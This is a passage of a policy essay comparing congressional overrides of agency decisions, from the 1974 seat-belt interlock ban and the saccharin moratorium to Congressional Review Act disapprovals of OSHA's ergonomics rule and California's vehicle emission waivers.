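Section 1713 is fifteen years old, and courts are still hearing arguments about the wolves it delisted. Two overrides from the 1970s are easier to judge, because researchers have had about half a century to study what Congress gave up. In 1974 Congress stopped the federal car safety agency from requiring a device that made people fasten their seat belts. In 1977 it stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from banning the sweetener saccharin. Both decisions were popular, but later evidence supports the saccharin decision much better than the seat-belt one.

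### The car that would not start

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards for new cars. Cars had to have seat belts from the late 1960s, but in the early 1970s only 12 to 15 percent of people wore them. The agency wanted devices that protect people automatically, mainly air bags, but these were not ready. As a stopgap, it let carmakers choose between automatic protection and an interlock for cars built from 15 August 1973. The interlock kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. A court then struck down most of the automatic-protection standard because of a flaw in its crash test but left the interlock standing, as Mashaw and Harfst recount in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017). Most 1974 models had an interlock.

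Cars from the previous two years had only a buzzer and a warning light, which drivers avoided by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind the seat. The interlock was harder to bypass because it checked that someone had sat down before fastening the belt.

NHTSA had done little to find out how drivers would react. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review Congress requested from the National Academies, could find only one study the agency had funded before the rule, and it used rental cars. In that study, belt use was higher with an interlock than with no device, but not significantly higher than with a buzzer. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. Several later studies measured belt use on the road.

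| Study | Belt use without interlock | Belt use with interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Rental cars, before the rule | 23% with no device, about 50% with a buzzer | 56% |
| 138 roadside sites in six urban areas | 28% (1973 cars with a buzzer) | 59% |
| 19 cities | 28% (1973 cars with a buzzer) | 67% |
| Private cars, 1974 | 3–6% (1973 cars) | 64% in February, 41% in November |
| Survey some years later | 21% (1976 cars) | 29% (1974 cars) |

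The private-car study gives a much lower figure for 1973 cars than the others do, probably because it counted only people wearing both a lap and a shoulder belt. Drivers of new 1974 cars were at first at least twice as likely to wear a belt as drivers of 1973 cars, but the effect then shrank. A notice by the agency in the Federal Register (2013) attributes the fall during 1974 to mechanical faults and to drivers learning to bypass the system. In that study, 59 percent of owners viewed the interlock unfavourably, and only 54 percent said they had not defeated or bypassed it. The last row of the table comes from a survey reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, by which time most of the gain had disappeared.

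### October 1974

The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly described the annoyance in her column *Auto Seat Belts*. She could not move her new car in or out of the garage without finding and fastening the belt. The law barred her dealer from disabling the interlock, so after two weeks her teenage sons did it. She also disliked the buzzer, but called the dashboard warning light "harmless and probably helpful".

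Many other motorists wrote to Congress. In the summer of 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to attach an amendment to a transport spending bill that would have ended the interlock and the buzzer, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. The amendment would also have prevented the agency from requiring air bags, though judging by the debate, few members had noticed.

Congress enacted the final version in an ordinary safety statute, the Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments, which became law on 27 October 1974. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2009), no safety standard could "require or allow" a manufacturer to comply by using an interlock, or a buzzer that sounded beyond the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Carmakers could still install either device voluntarily. The statute also gave Congress a legislative veto over later standards for devices such as air bags,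 a power that ended with the 1983 *Chadha* decision.

The ban on interlocks was a policy choice that a legislature may reasonably make. Engineers could measure how many more people buckled up, but their data could not show how much irritation a driver should put up with for his own safety. The eight-second limit, however, was a technical specification, and the Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for it. NHTSA then required a warning of four to eight seconds and tested it on 818 rental cars at the Phoenix airport. Of the drivers who heard the chime, 13.1 percent wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those in cars with no reminder. The agency therefore knew by July 1976 that the only reminder it could require had almost no effect.

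### From the ban to the reminder rules of 2025

Carmakers were slow to use the freedom they still had. Ford introduced a reminder that chimed on and off for up to five minutes, and an early evaluation in Oklahoma found belt use of 76 percent in Fords with the reminder and 71 percent in Fords without it. The Transportation Research Board calculated that a nationwide gain of that size would save at least 1,250 lives a year. It recommended that Congress lift the eight-second limit but saw no compelling need to lift the ban on requiring interlocks.

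Congress followed most of that advice eight years later, in the Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act of 2012. It abolished the limit on reminders and directed NHTSA to begin work on warnings for rear seats. Under the current text, *Nonuse of safety belts* in the U.S. Code, a standard still may not require an interlock, but NHTSA may now accept one as a way of complying. BMW promptly asked to use interlocks instead of passing crash tests with unbelted dummies. NHTSA refused in 2013 because it had too little evidence on whether drivers would accept the device or what would happen to people who got around it.

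The new reminder standard took much longer. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) requires a sound lasting at least 30 seconds when someone in either outer front seat is unbelted. Once the car reaches about 6 miles per hour, the sound must continue until the person buckles up. For the rear seats, the rule requires a light at the start of each trip, and a light and sound if someone unfastens a belt during the trip. Front-seat systems had to comply by September 2026 and rear-seat systems a year later. Carmakers said they could not validate the software in time, and in April 2026 NHTSA (2026), in an interim rule under the same title, moved both dates to 1 September 2028. Congress is mainly responsible for the delay up to 2012, although the agency could have required a longer-lasting light in the meantime. The agency and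 the industry are mostly responsible for the delay from 2012 to 2028.

### How many lives

Safety advocates estimated in 1974 that interlocks might save ten thousand lives a year, according to Mashaw and Harfst. The estimate seems to depend on nearly everyone in every car wearing a belt, but belt use in the 1974 cars never came close to that.

A cruder calculation gives a lower range. NHTSA has estimated at different times that each extra percentage point of belt use saves 200 or 250 lives a year. The gap in belt use between cars with and without interlocks was 31 points in the roadside study and about 8 points in the later survey. If every car on the road had an interlock, gaps of that size would mean between about 1,600 and 7,800 lives saved a year. This is only a rough guide, because the per-point estimates date from the 2000s and 2010s, by which time cars, roads and the kinds of people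 who went unbelted had all changed.

The interlock ban may account for less of the loss than the buzzer limit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, lent cars to 49 part-time belt users who had recently received a seat-belt ticket and pooled the results with an earlier trial. Some cars had reminders that sounded for 100 seconds or indefinitely. Others had interlocks that limited the car to 15 miles per hour or kept it out of gear. IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019) reports that the two persistent reminders and the speed interlock each raised belt use by 30 to 34 percent compared with a weak intermittent chime, while the gear interlock raised it by only 16 percent. A 34 percent increase across every vehicle in the country would save 1,489 lives a year. The sample was small, and people may behave better in a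 borrowed car, but the result has a plausible explanation. Most part-time users forget to buckle up, so a persistent noise works on them, while determined non-users defeat both reminders and interlocks by buckling the belt behind their backs.

The objections of 1974 also had some merit. Two of the IIHS drivers said the speed interlock had slowed the car suddenly because groceries or other objects registered as an unbelted passenger, and two thought a sudden slowdown had nearly caused a crash. In the earlier trial, about 80 percent of participants found a gearshift interlock acceptable, but only 32 percent favoured one that blocked the ignition, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

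The stakes are smaller for today's cars. NHTSA calculated that 2,549 more people would have survived crashes in 2017 if everyone had worn a belt. It expects the 2025 rule to save only about 50 lives and prevent 500 injuries a year, largely because most carmakers already install front-seat reminders that last far longer than the old minimum.

### Saccharin and the Delaney clause

The FDA had much less discretion over saccharin than NHTSA had over cars. The Delaney clause, which Representative James Delaney of New York added to the food law in 1958, bars any additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Most safety laws let a regulator consider how large a risk is, and often whether the benefits justify it. Under the Delaney clause, the FDA must prohibit an additive after a single finding that it gives rats tumours at a very high dose, however small the risk to people and however useful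 the product.

In a Canadian experiment, researchers fed rats a diet that was 5 percent saccharin and gave the same diet to their offspring, whose exposure began before birth. About a quarter of the male offspring developed bladder tumours, compared with none in the group that ate no saccharin. In response, the FDA moved in April 1977 to ban saccharin as a food additive while considering whether to let shops sell it as a non-prescription drug. The Americans who used it, mostly diabetics and people watching their weight, were consuming more than five million pounds a year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *FDA Officially Bans Saccharin as Food*. They had no other calorie-free sweetener, because the FDA had banned cyclamate in 1969 for similar reasons.

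A person would have needed about 800 diet drinks a day to match the rats' dose, which made the ban easy to mock. But toxicologists had a good reason for using such high doses. If a substance gave cancer to one person in 10,000, it would cause 22,000 cases among 220 million Americans, yet an experiment with 100 rats would almost certainly find none. So researchers raise the dose until the effect is large enough to see, then estimate the risk at ordinary doses by assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose. Dudley places this step, from high doses in animals to low doses in people, between fact and policy.

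The estimates depended almost entirely on that step. The FDA calculated that if every American drank one large diet drink a day, it could cause up to 1,200 extra bladder cancers a year. In 1978 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the question and reported estimates ranging from less than one case to more than a million over seventy years, depending on the mathematical model and the method of scaling from rats to humans.

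### The moratorium and the label

The U.S. Congress' *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which President Carter signed on 23 November, barred the government from restricting saccharin for 18 months. It ordered studies of the sweetener's toxicity and possible health benefits, and of how the government regulated carcinogens in food. It also required every product containing saccharin to carry a warning that the sweetener "has been determined to cause cancer in laboratory animals". The Act did not repeal the Delaney clause or declare saccharin safe. A study that a Senate subcommittee had commissioned accepted the animal evidence, but Congress declined to treat that evidence as decisive.

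Supporters of the ban feared that this would eventually lead to the end of the clause. *Sack Saccharin*, published in Science for the People, a magazine of left-wing scientists, argued that people who relied on saccharin would probably soon have alternatives and that the law should be strengthened to require thorough testing of any additive before it went on sale. The FDA did approve an alternative, aspartame, for dry foods in 1981 and for soft drinks in 1983.

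The U.S. Congress (1980) extended the moratorium to June 1981 and kept renewing it into the 1990s. Meanwhile, evidence from studies of people accumulated. In 1980, the National Cancer Institute compared about 3,000 bladder cancer patients with 5,800 other people and found no higher risk overall among those who had used artificial sweeteners, although a few groups of heavy users had a somewhat higher risk.

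Laboratory work then explained why the rats developed tumours. At very high doses, sodium saccharin causes crystals containing calcium phosphate to form in a rat's urine. The crystals damage the lining of the bladder, the lining grows new cells to repair itself, and years of rapid cell division produce tumours. Rat urine is more concentrated than human urine and contains far more protein, so the crystals do not form in people who use saccharin. This mechanism causes no cancer below the dose at which crystals form, whereas the standard method assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose. In 1999 the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded that the mechanism was not relevant to humans.

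The FDA had already withdrawn its proposal in 1991. In 2000 the National Toxicology Program, which keeps the official federal list of carcinogens, removed saccharin from it. Congress then abolished the warning label after 23 years, through a spending-bill provision that its sponsors called the SWEETEST Act, as Food Engineering's *Congress clears saccharin* reported. The Environmental Protection Agency kept saccharin on its own list of hazardous substances for another ten years. The libertarian magazine Reason covered the delay with amusement in *Saccharin Saga*.

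### When a legislature can correct its experts

The best argument for letting legislators overrule an agency holds even if the agency knows more science than they do. A legislature gives an agency one job, such as reducing road deaths or keeping carcinogens out of food, and may forbid it to consider anything else. The agency can then be right about its own subject and still make a bad decision, because it gives no weight to drawbacks outside that subject, particularly small annoyances spread over millions of people. Legislators hear about those annoyances because people write to them. If a statute forces a foolish result, the agency cannot fix it by reasoning better, because only legislators can change its instructions.

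Saccharin fits this argument well. The FDA read the experiment correctly and acted within its powers, under a statute that did not let it weigh benefits against risks. Congress suspended the statute for saccharin alone and required a warning label, which left the decision to the consumers who would bear the risk.

Yet Congress was also lucky, because toxicologists did not discover the crystals until after it acted in 1977. If the FDA's upper estimate had been correct, 23 years of continued sales could have led to as many as 27,600 extra cancers, although many would have appeared after that period because bladder tumours take so long to develop. Legislators can still claim that it was reasonable to warn people and pay for more research when estimates ranged from almost nothing to more than a million cases.

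The interlock is a harder test for the argument, which only partly passes. NHTSA had relied on a single study of rental cars, in which drivers have little reason to tamper with the equipment. Angry letters from owners were better evidence of how people would treat the device in their own cars. Opposition also extended beyond a vocal minority. In a 1978 national survey, people preferred automatic crash protection to measures that forced them to act, such as interlocks or belt laws, by two to one. But the people an interlock would have saved could not write in, and no one, including them, could have known who they were.

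Public tolerance also changed. In 1984 states began to pass belt laws, which compel belt use at least as firmly as an interlock does. Together with police enforcement, these laws account for most of the rise in belt use from about 14 percent in 1984 to 75 percent in 2002. Front-seat use reached almost 92 percent in 2022. The public did refuse interlocks in 1974, but that refusal was a poor guide to what people would accept ten years later, and Congress had turned it into permanent law.

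The argument fails completely for the eight-second limit. Congress could learn from drivers' complaints that a buzzer was irritating, and it could have told the agency to find a reminder that people would tolerate. Instead, Congress chose the eight-second limit without testing whether a sound that short would have any effect, and barred the agency from requiring a longer one.

The two statutes also differed in whether Congress had to revisit them. The saccharin moratorium expired unless members voted to renew it, and Congress dropped the warning label within a year of toxicologists revising their view. The interlock ban had no end date. Congress first asked for a review of the restrictions in 2001, 25 years after the Phoenix test had shown that the short chime did not work, and took another eleven years to lift the limit on the chime.

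## The 2001 ergonomics rule and the Congressional Review Act

The seat-belt and saccharin overrides each took a full bill. In March 2001, Congress used a faster route for the first time, a disapproval resolution under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), to overturn a rule meant to prevent back strain and hand injuries at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, had worked on the rule for about ten years and has not proposed another ergonomics rule since.

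### The procedure

Before a rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both houses of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The agency includes a short statement and any cost-benefit analysis it has done. A major rule, usually one with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, cannot take effect for at least 60 days. GAO reports to Congress on each major rule within 15 days, but it mainly checks whether the agency followed the required procedures and does not assess the science.

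Members then have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a resolution of disapproval. The Senate's fast procedure is available for 60 days of session, which can take several months because Congress is often away. If Congress adjourns for the year first, the count starts again on the 15th day of the next session, so a newly elected Congress can vote to overturn rules from the last months of the old one. For the Congress that met in January 2025, this covered rules issued from 16 August 2024 onward, according to the American Action Forum (2025), a centre-right think tank that tracks the resolutions.

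The Act prescribes the resolution's wording. Members fill in the agency and the subject, and the text reads that "such rule shall have no force or effect". They cannot add reasons or keep parts of the rule.

A Senate committee cannot block the resolution by refusing to act on it. After 20 calendar days, 30 senators can sign a discharge petition, which moves it from the committee to the Senate's calendar. Senators cannot debate, and so cannot filibuster, the motion to take it up. They can debate the resolution itself for at most ten hours, cannot amend it, and can pass it by simple majority. The House has no special procedure and doesn't need one, since its majority can bring up any bill on its own terms. The president then signs or vetoes the resolution.

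A signed resolution cancels the rule as if it had never taken effect. It also bars the agency from reissuing the rule in "substantially the same form", or issuing a new one that is substantially the same, unless a later law specifically authorises it. Another clause bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under the Act. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) explains that courts have generally relied on that clause to dismiss claims that an agency failed to submit a rule. Two federal appeals courts did consider whether the Act is constitutional, and both upheld it.

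### Ten years of work on ergonomics

Ergonomics is the practice of fitting a job to the worker's body, for example by raising a bench or providing a hoist. It aims to prevent musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries to muscles, tendons, joints and nerves such as back pain and carpal tunnel syndrome. Elizabeth Dole, labour secretary to the first President Bush, promised an ergonomics rule in 1990, and OSHA asked for public comments in 1992. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they used riders on several spending bills to keep OSHA from issuing one.

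Opponents of an ergonomics rule said nobody had shown that work caused musculoskeletal disorders. In 1997 the federal research institute NIOSH reviewed the epidemiology and found a consistent relationship between the disorders and physical factors at work, especially at high exposure. The next year the National Research Council brought together another group of experts, who also addressed seven questions from Representative Robert Livingston, the Republican chairman of the House spending committee. Congress then requested a third review, which began in January 1999 and was to take two years.

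OSHA did not wait for it. The agency proposed a rule in November 1999 and published the final version on 14 November 2000, a week after a presidential election whose result was still in dispute. GAO's *Department of Labor, Occupational Safety and Health Administration* records that GAO received the rule the same day. Employers had to tell workers about musculoskeletal disorders and how to report them. If a worker reported a disorder and the job involved enough lifting, repetition or awkward posture, the employer had to analyse the job and fix it. An injured worker could also keep full pay on lighter duties, or 90 percent of pay at home, for up to 90 days.

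The table compares the estimates in OSHA (1999), the proposal, with those OSHA gave for the final rule.

| Estimate | Proposal, 1999 | Final rule, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | 1.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Employees covered | 27.3 million | 102 million |
| Disorders prevented over ten years | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| Annual benefits | $9.1 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Annual cost per problem job fixed | $150 | $250 |

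The benefit estimate stayed at $9.1 billion although the number of disorders prevented rose by half, which suggests that the estimate was less precise than it looked. OSHA estimated that the final rule would cost $4.5 billion a year, or $250 for each of the 18 million jobs it expected employers to fix. At about $500 per job, costs would have equalled benefits.

Critics thought the true figure was well above that. Wilson (2000), in *OSHA's Ergonomics Rule*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, pointed out that OSHA had left state and local governments out of its cost estimate for the proposal. Including them added $497 million a year, and Wilson noted that other forecasts were higher still. FindLaw's *Proposed OSHA Rule Could Force Redesign of 4.5 Million Jobs* reports a federal small-business agency's claim that the rule would cost more than $81 billion in the first year alone.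 A first-year cost is not comparable with an annual average, but a gap that wide probably reflects different ideas of what fixing a job involves, which can range from buying a cheap footrest to rebuilding a production line for millions of dollars.

The third review, the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *Musculoskeletal Disorders and the Workplace* (2001), came out on 17 January 2001, the day after the rule took effect. Its 19-member panel concluded that heavy lifting, repetitive motion and stressful working conditions contribute to disorders of the back and arms, and that well-designed programmes reduce these disorders. The review estimated that nearly a million people took time off work for them in 1999. EHS Today's *Scientists Confirm Some Jobs Cause MSDs* (2001) puts the yearly cost at $45 billion to $54 billion in compensation, lost wages and lost productivity.

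The review made it hard to argue that the disorders had nothing to do with work. But it did not assess OSHA's rule, and a finding that good programmes help does not settle whether legislators should require them of six million employers, or who should pay an injured worker's wages.

### March 2001

The look-back let the new Congress treat the rule as newly submitted. On 1 March Senator Don Nickles of Oklahoma, a Republican who had helped write the Act, introduced the resolution. Supporters discharged it from committee by petition, without a hearing. The Senate passed it on 6 March by 56 votes to 44, with six Democrats joining all 50 Republicans, and the House passed it the next day by 223 to 206. President George W. Bush signed it on 20 March. Most of the employers' duties under the rule would have begun that October.

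Congress commissioned a review of the science, then cancelled the rule seven weeks after the review broadly supported the rule's premise. OSHA had weakened its position by finishing the rule before the review that was supposed to inform it. Many opponents objected mainly to the cost, the vague triggers and the pay guarantee, which are proper matters for elected officials to decide. But the resolution did not record which objection had prevailed, so OSHA had no official statement of what an acceptable rule would look like.

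Elaine Chao, the new labour secretary, had told senators before the vote that she would pursue a comprehensive approach to ergonomics, which might include new rulemaking. A senator who wanted a better rule could therefore vote in good conscience to cancel this one. In April 2002 Chao announced voluntary guidelines instead. OSHA has since written guidelines for industries such as nursing homes and poultry plants. It can also cite employers under the general duty clause of its 1970 statute, which requires workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, but it must prove the hazard in each case. In 2010 the agency proposed only to add a column for musculoskeletal disorders to employers' injury records, then withdrew the proposal in January 2011. California has had its own ergonomics standard since 1997. Washington State adopted a broader one in 2000, which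 voters repealed in 2003.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 520,000 musculoskeletal cases with days off work in 2001 and about 270,000 in 2018. The decline somewhat supports those who thought the problem would shrink without a federal rule. But the number was already falling in the 1990s, and other injuries fell too, though by less. These figures don't show how many more cases the rule would have prevented.

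### "Substantially the same"

The Act does not define the phrase. For 24 years no court ruled on whether a new rule was too close to a cancelled one, until a case about telephone companies. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued a large set of privacy rules for internet and phone providers, including rules on when to report data breaches. Congress cancelled the whole set in 2017. At the end of 2023 the FCC adopted a new rule on breach reporting alone, and industry groups sued.

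In the Sixth Circuit's *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC* (2025), two of three judges upheld the new rule. They held that the ban on judicial review did not apply, because the FCC had issued the rule under its communications statute and not "under" the CRA. They then reasoned that Congress had disapproved the 2016 order as a whole, so the two orders should be compared in full, and a rule on breaches alone was plainly not the same as a complete privacy code. The majority added that the two breach sections also differed. The new one covered relay services for people with hearing or speech impairments, made an exception for good-faith access to data, and gave companies more freedom in how they notified customers.

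Judge Richard Griffin dissented. The CRA borrows a definition of "rule" that covers "the whole or a part" of an agency statement. In his view, Congress had therefore disapproved each part, and an agency could not reissue one with technical changes. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In WLF Victory, Sixth Circuit Agrees to Reconsider Case* (2026) likens the FCC to a child who is told not to eat a pie and takes two or three slices.

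Both readings have awkward results. Under the majority's, an agency could reissue a cancelled ten-part rule as ten small rules. Under Griffin's, a resolution aimed at one bad section also blocks the harmless ones, because members of Congress cannot disapprove only part of a rule. On 31 July 2026 the full court agreed to rehear the case and vacated the panel's decision, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). Neenan (2026), in *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act*, reported that the judges asked both sides hard questions at the October argument. The court had not announced a decision by 5 December, so the phrase again has no authoritative meaning.

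The FCC is now led by Brendan Carr, who voted against the breach rule in 2023, yet in July 2026 its lawyers argued against a rehearing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Data Breach Rules Still Under Review, Agency Says* (2026), they called the industry's fears exaggerated because Congress can always disapprove the next rule too. But the president who appoints an agency's leaders will usually veto a resolution against their work, so Congress can rarely overturn a reissued rule until the presidency changes hands again.

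### Rules that came back

| Cancelled rule | Year cancelled | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace ergonomics | 2001 | No new federal rule |
| Coal mining near streams | 2017 | No new rule |
| Limits on arbitration clauses in bank contracts | 2017 | No new rule |
| Drug tests for people claiming unemployment pay | 2017 | New rule in 2019 giving states more flexibility |
| Disclosure of oil, gas and mining payments to governments | 2017 | New rule in 2020 requiring less detail |
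| Broadband and telephone privacy | 2017 | Breach-reporting part returned in 2023; in court |

Agencies replaced the drug-testing and mining-payment rules because separate statutes required them to have such rules. Cancelling a rule leaves the underlying statute in place, so an agency can be required to regulate but barred from doing so in the same way. Both replacements moved in the direction that supporters of the resolutions wanted, and Congress left them alone. No separate statute required OSHA to issue an ergonomics rule. It would have had to spend years on a new rule that a court might strike down for resembling the old one, without knowing beforehand how different it had to be. Only the FCC brought back a provision against the wishes of those who had cancelled it, and that provision was challenged in court.

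Employment lawyers writing on Mondaq in October 2025 thought the panel's reasoning gave OSHA a viable way to issue a materially different ergonomics rule, but the panel's decision no longer stands.

The Environmental Protection Agency will face a similar conflict. A 2022 statute requires it to charge oil and gas companies for excess methane emissions. In 2025 Congress cancelled the rule implementing the charge and postponed the charge itself to 2034, but did not repeal it. The agency will eventually have to write another rule under the same detailed requirements, which leave little room to make it different from the first.

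### When Congress uses the Act

The counts below combine Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* with Pew Research Center's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026). Some other tallies date all 16 resolutions from Trump's first term to 2017.

| Year | Resolutions signed | President whose officials made the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 0 | |
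| 2001 | 1 | Clinton |
| 2002–2016 | 0 | |
| 2017 | 15 | Obama |
| 2018 | 1 | Obama |
| 2019–2020 | 0 | |
| 2021 | 3 | Trump |
| 2022–2024 | 0 | |
| 2025 | 22 | Biden |
| 2026, to 15 October | 1 | Biden |

Of the 43 resolutions, 41 became law in the first year after the presidency changed parties, and in each of those years the new president's party also controlled both houses. Trump signed 39 of the 43. Presidents vetoed another 17 resolutions, all against rules from their own administrations, and Biden issued eleven of those vetoes. The jump in 2025 came partly because Congress began using the Act against decisions that agencies had never treated as rules, such as California's car standards and federal land plans. The Senate passed two more resolutions on 3 December 2026, against pollution rules for California's ports, and sent them to the president.

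A rule's exposure to the Act therefore depends more on when it is issued than on its quality. Even a weak rule is normally out of reach if it is issued by the spring of an election year, while a careful rule issued that November is exposed. The Biden administration knew this and issued important rules early in 2024. Issuing rules early may protect them but leave agencies less time to gather evidence. Agencies can also protect guidance and other informal decisions by submitting them to Congress promptly, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) advises, because the 60-day period does not start until Congress receives them.

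Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and may then pass resolutions against the current administration's rules. Brugger (2026), in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*, expected the president to veto them. Unless two thirds of each house vote to override a veto, the next real chance to overturn rules this way will come only if the presidency changes parties after the 2028 election.

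### Accountability and its limits

Defenders of the Act argue that Congress delegates lawmaking power to agencies and must be able to take it back. No member of Congress voted for the ergonomics rule, which would have governed the workplaces of 102 million people, yet without the Act, Congress would have needed 60 votes in the Senate to undo it. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation told Brugger that the Act, used broadly, was the only way to hold elected officials accountable for such changes. The 2001 vote also compares well with the wolf rider of 2011, because Congress voted openly on a single rule and every member had to go on the record.

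Critics object that the Act requires so little of those members. Congress can cancel a rule after at most ten hours of debate, without the explanation an agency would have to give for repealing it, and without saying whether it doubts the science or only dislikes the cost. It also cannot send the rule back for revision. In 2001, it could not remove the pay guarantee and keep the duty to fix dangerous jobs, even if most members would have preferred that.

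The defenders' argument from symmetry also fails for the ban on similar rules. If 51 senators can undo a rule that an agency made without a vote, the same number should presumably be able to let the agency try again. But the Act requires a new law, which in practice takes 60 Senate votes. A simple majority can thus impose a ban that a later simple majority cannot lift, even if the evidence has changed.

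## California's car standards and federal land plans, 2025-2026

The 60-day limit in the Congressional Review Act does not start until an agency sends its decision to Congress, so it never starts for decisions that agencies did not send because they did not consider them rules. In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration and Republicans in Congress used this gap to target decisions up to 17 years old, including the federal permissions behind California's vehicle standards, management plans for federal land, and a ban on mining near a wilderness in Minnesota.

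### The Clean Air Act waiver

In 1967 Congress barred the states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, because manufacturers feared having to meet different standards in every state. It made an exception for California, which had severe smog and had begun statewide controls about ten years before the federal government. California writes a standard, determines that its standards taken together protect health at least as well as the federal ones, and asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban.

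EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California's determination is arbitrary, that the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards are inconsistent with the Clean Air Act's section on federal vehicle standards, which mostly means that manufacturers lack the time or technology to comply. Opponents of the waiver have to prove one of these grounds. EPA therefore makes a narrow technical judgement and does not decide whether California's policy is a good idea. It has refused a waiver outright only once, according to Judge Beryl Howell's *Memorandum Opinion* of September 2026, a ruling from the federal district court in Washington on the latest dispute. That refusal, in 2008, concerned greenhouse gases, and EPA reversed it the next year under a new president.

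Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt standards identical to California's. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have adopted at least some of them, and the states that follow California account for about 40 percent of new car registrations. Federal standards have often followed California's too. According to the State of California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the national limits phased in from 1994 were based on ones the state adopted in 1989.

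### Three waivers cancelled in 2025

In February 2025 EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that he would send Congress three waivers the Biden administration had granted California. The first let the state require a rising share of new cars sold to be zero-emission, reaching 100 percent in 2035. The second let it require zero-emission or near-zero-emission models to make up 40 to 75 percent of new truck sales by 2035, depending on the type of truck. The third let it tighten limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy engines. The Heritage Foundation's 2023 policy guide for a Republican administration, known as Project 2025, had recommended using the Congressional Review Act against "quasi-regulatory actions" as well as regulations.

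EPA had stated in each waiver that the Act did not apply, because a waiver is not a rule. GAO, which advises Congress on what the Act covers, had reached the same view of an earlier California waiver in 2023 and repeated it in March 2025. GAO reasoned that a waiver is an order because it gives California permission to enforce one programme. It added that even if a waiver were a rule, the Act would exempt it as a rule "of particular applicability", since it addresses one named party. When GAO asked EPA to explain its change of position, EPA did not answer the question.

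The Senate parliamentarian, the official who advises senators on procedure, heard both sides and agreed with GAO. Her advice does not bind the Senate, but several senators did not want to vote to overrule her. On 21 May the majority leader, John Thune, gave them an alternative by raising a point of order, a procedural question that a simple majority can settle. The Senate adopted it, which made the fast procedure available to any resolution that met the Act's own requirements, and also to any resolution against an action that GAO had found to be a rule. GAO had found that the waivers were not rules, so the resolutions against them could qualify only on the first basis. In effect, a GAO finding that an action was not a rule did not rule out the fast procedure.

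The House had already passed the three resolutions on 30 April and 1 May. The one on cars had the widest support, passing the House by 246 votes to 164, with 35 Democrats in favor, and the Senate by 51 to 44. President Trump signed all three on 12 June. A national legislature can reasonably decide how far one state should shape the national car market, and Congress had decided this differently in 1967. But the resolutions contained no finding that California had failed any of the three tests, and their fixed wording did not allow one.

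The administration could have had EPA withdraw the waivers, but that route is slower. EPA proposed to withdraw parts of a 2013 waiver in August 2018, took comments, and finished in September 2019. The next administration restored that waiver in 2022. The three resolutions took four months from announcement to signature, and they bar EPA from granting substantially the same waiver again without a new law.

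### The states' lawsuit

California and ten other states sued in the federal district court for northern California on the day the president signed the resolutions. They argued that EPA had no power to relabel the waivers and that the resolutions violated the separation of powers and the rights of the states. According to FreightWaves' *Federal government fires back in court over California waiver cancellation*, the government responded first that the Congressional Review Act bars judicial review. The Justice Department also argued that each house of Congress is the only judge of its own procedure, and that it makes no difference whether the waivers were rules or orders, because Congress has invalidated them either way. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Leave to File Brief*, the U.S. House of Representatives asked to file a brief supporting the government.

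The government's last argument is hard to answer. Each resolution is a statute that both houses passed and the president signed, and Congress could have cancelled the waivers through an ordinary bill. The fast procedure let supporters pass the resolutions without 60 Senate votes, but a court is unlikely to enforce the Senate's own rule against the Senate.

Judge Haywood Gilliam heard the government's motion to dismiss on 19 February 2026 (Oregon Department of Justice, *Vehicle Emissions Standards*). He told the states that some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" under the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (Atkins 2026, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*). In that case the appeals court held that passing a disapproval resolution is an action under the Congressional Review Act, so courts cannot hear claims that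 someone violated the Act's requirements in the process. Gilliam also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had proceeded (Vadum 2026, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*). The motion was still pending in early September 2026, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq, *District Court Enjoins EPA From Reclassifying California's Clean Air Act Waivers*.

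### Howell's injunction

On 12 June 2026, exactly a year after the president signed the resolutions, EPA sent Congress four more waivers. The oldest, from 2009, allowed California's first greenhouse gas standards for cars. The others were the 2013 waiver for a package of car standards, the 2022 decision that restored it, and a waiver for small engines such as those in leaf blowers and lawn mowers. In its press release, EPA (2026) argued that earlier administrations had broken the law by not sending these decisions to Congress for review. It called the decisions rules because they had "prospective, national effects" through the other states that adopted California's standards.

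California sued ten days later, this time in Washington and before Congress had voted. It challenged only EPA's decision to treat the waivers as rules, not the report to Congress. On 2 September, Howell granted a preliminary injunction.

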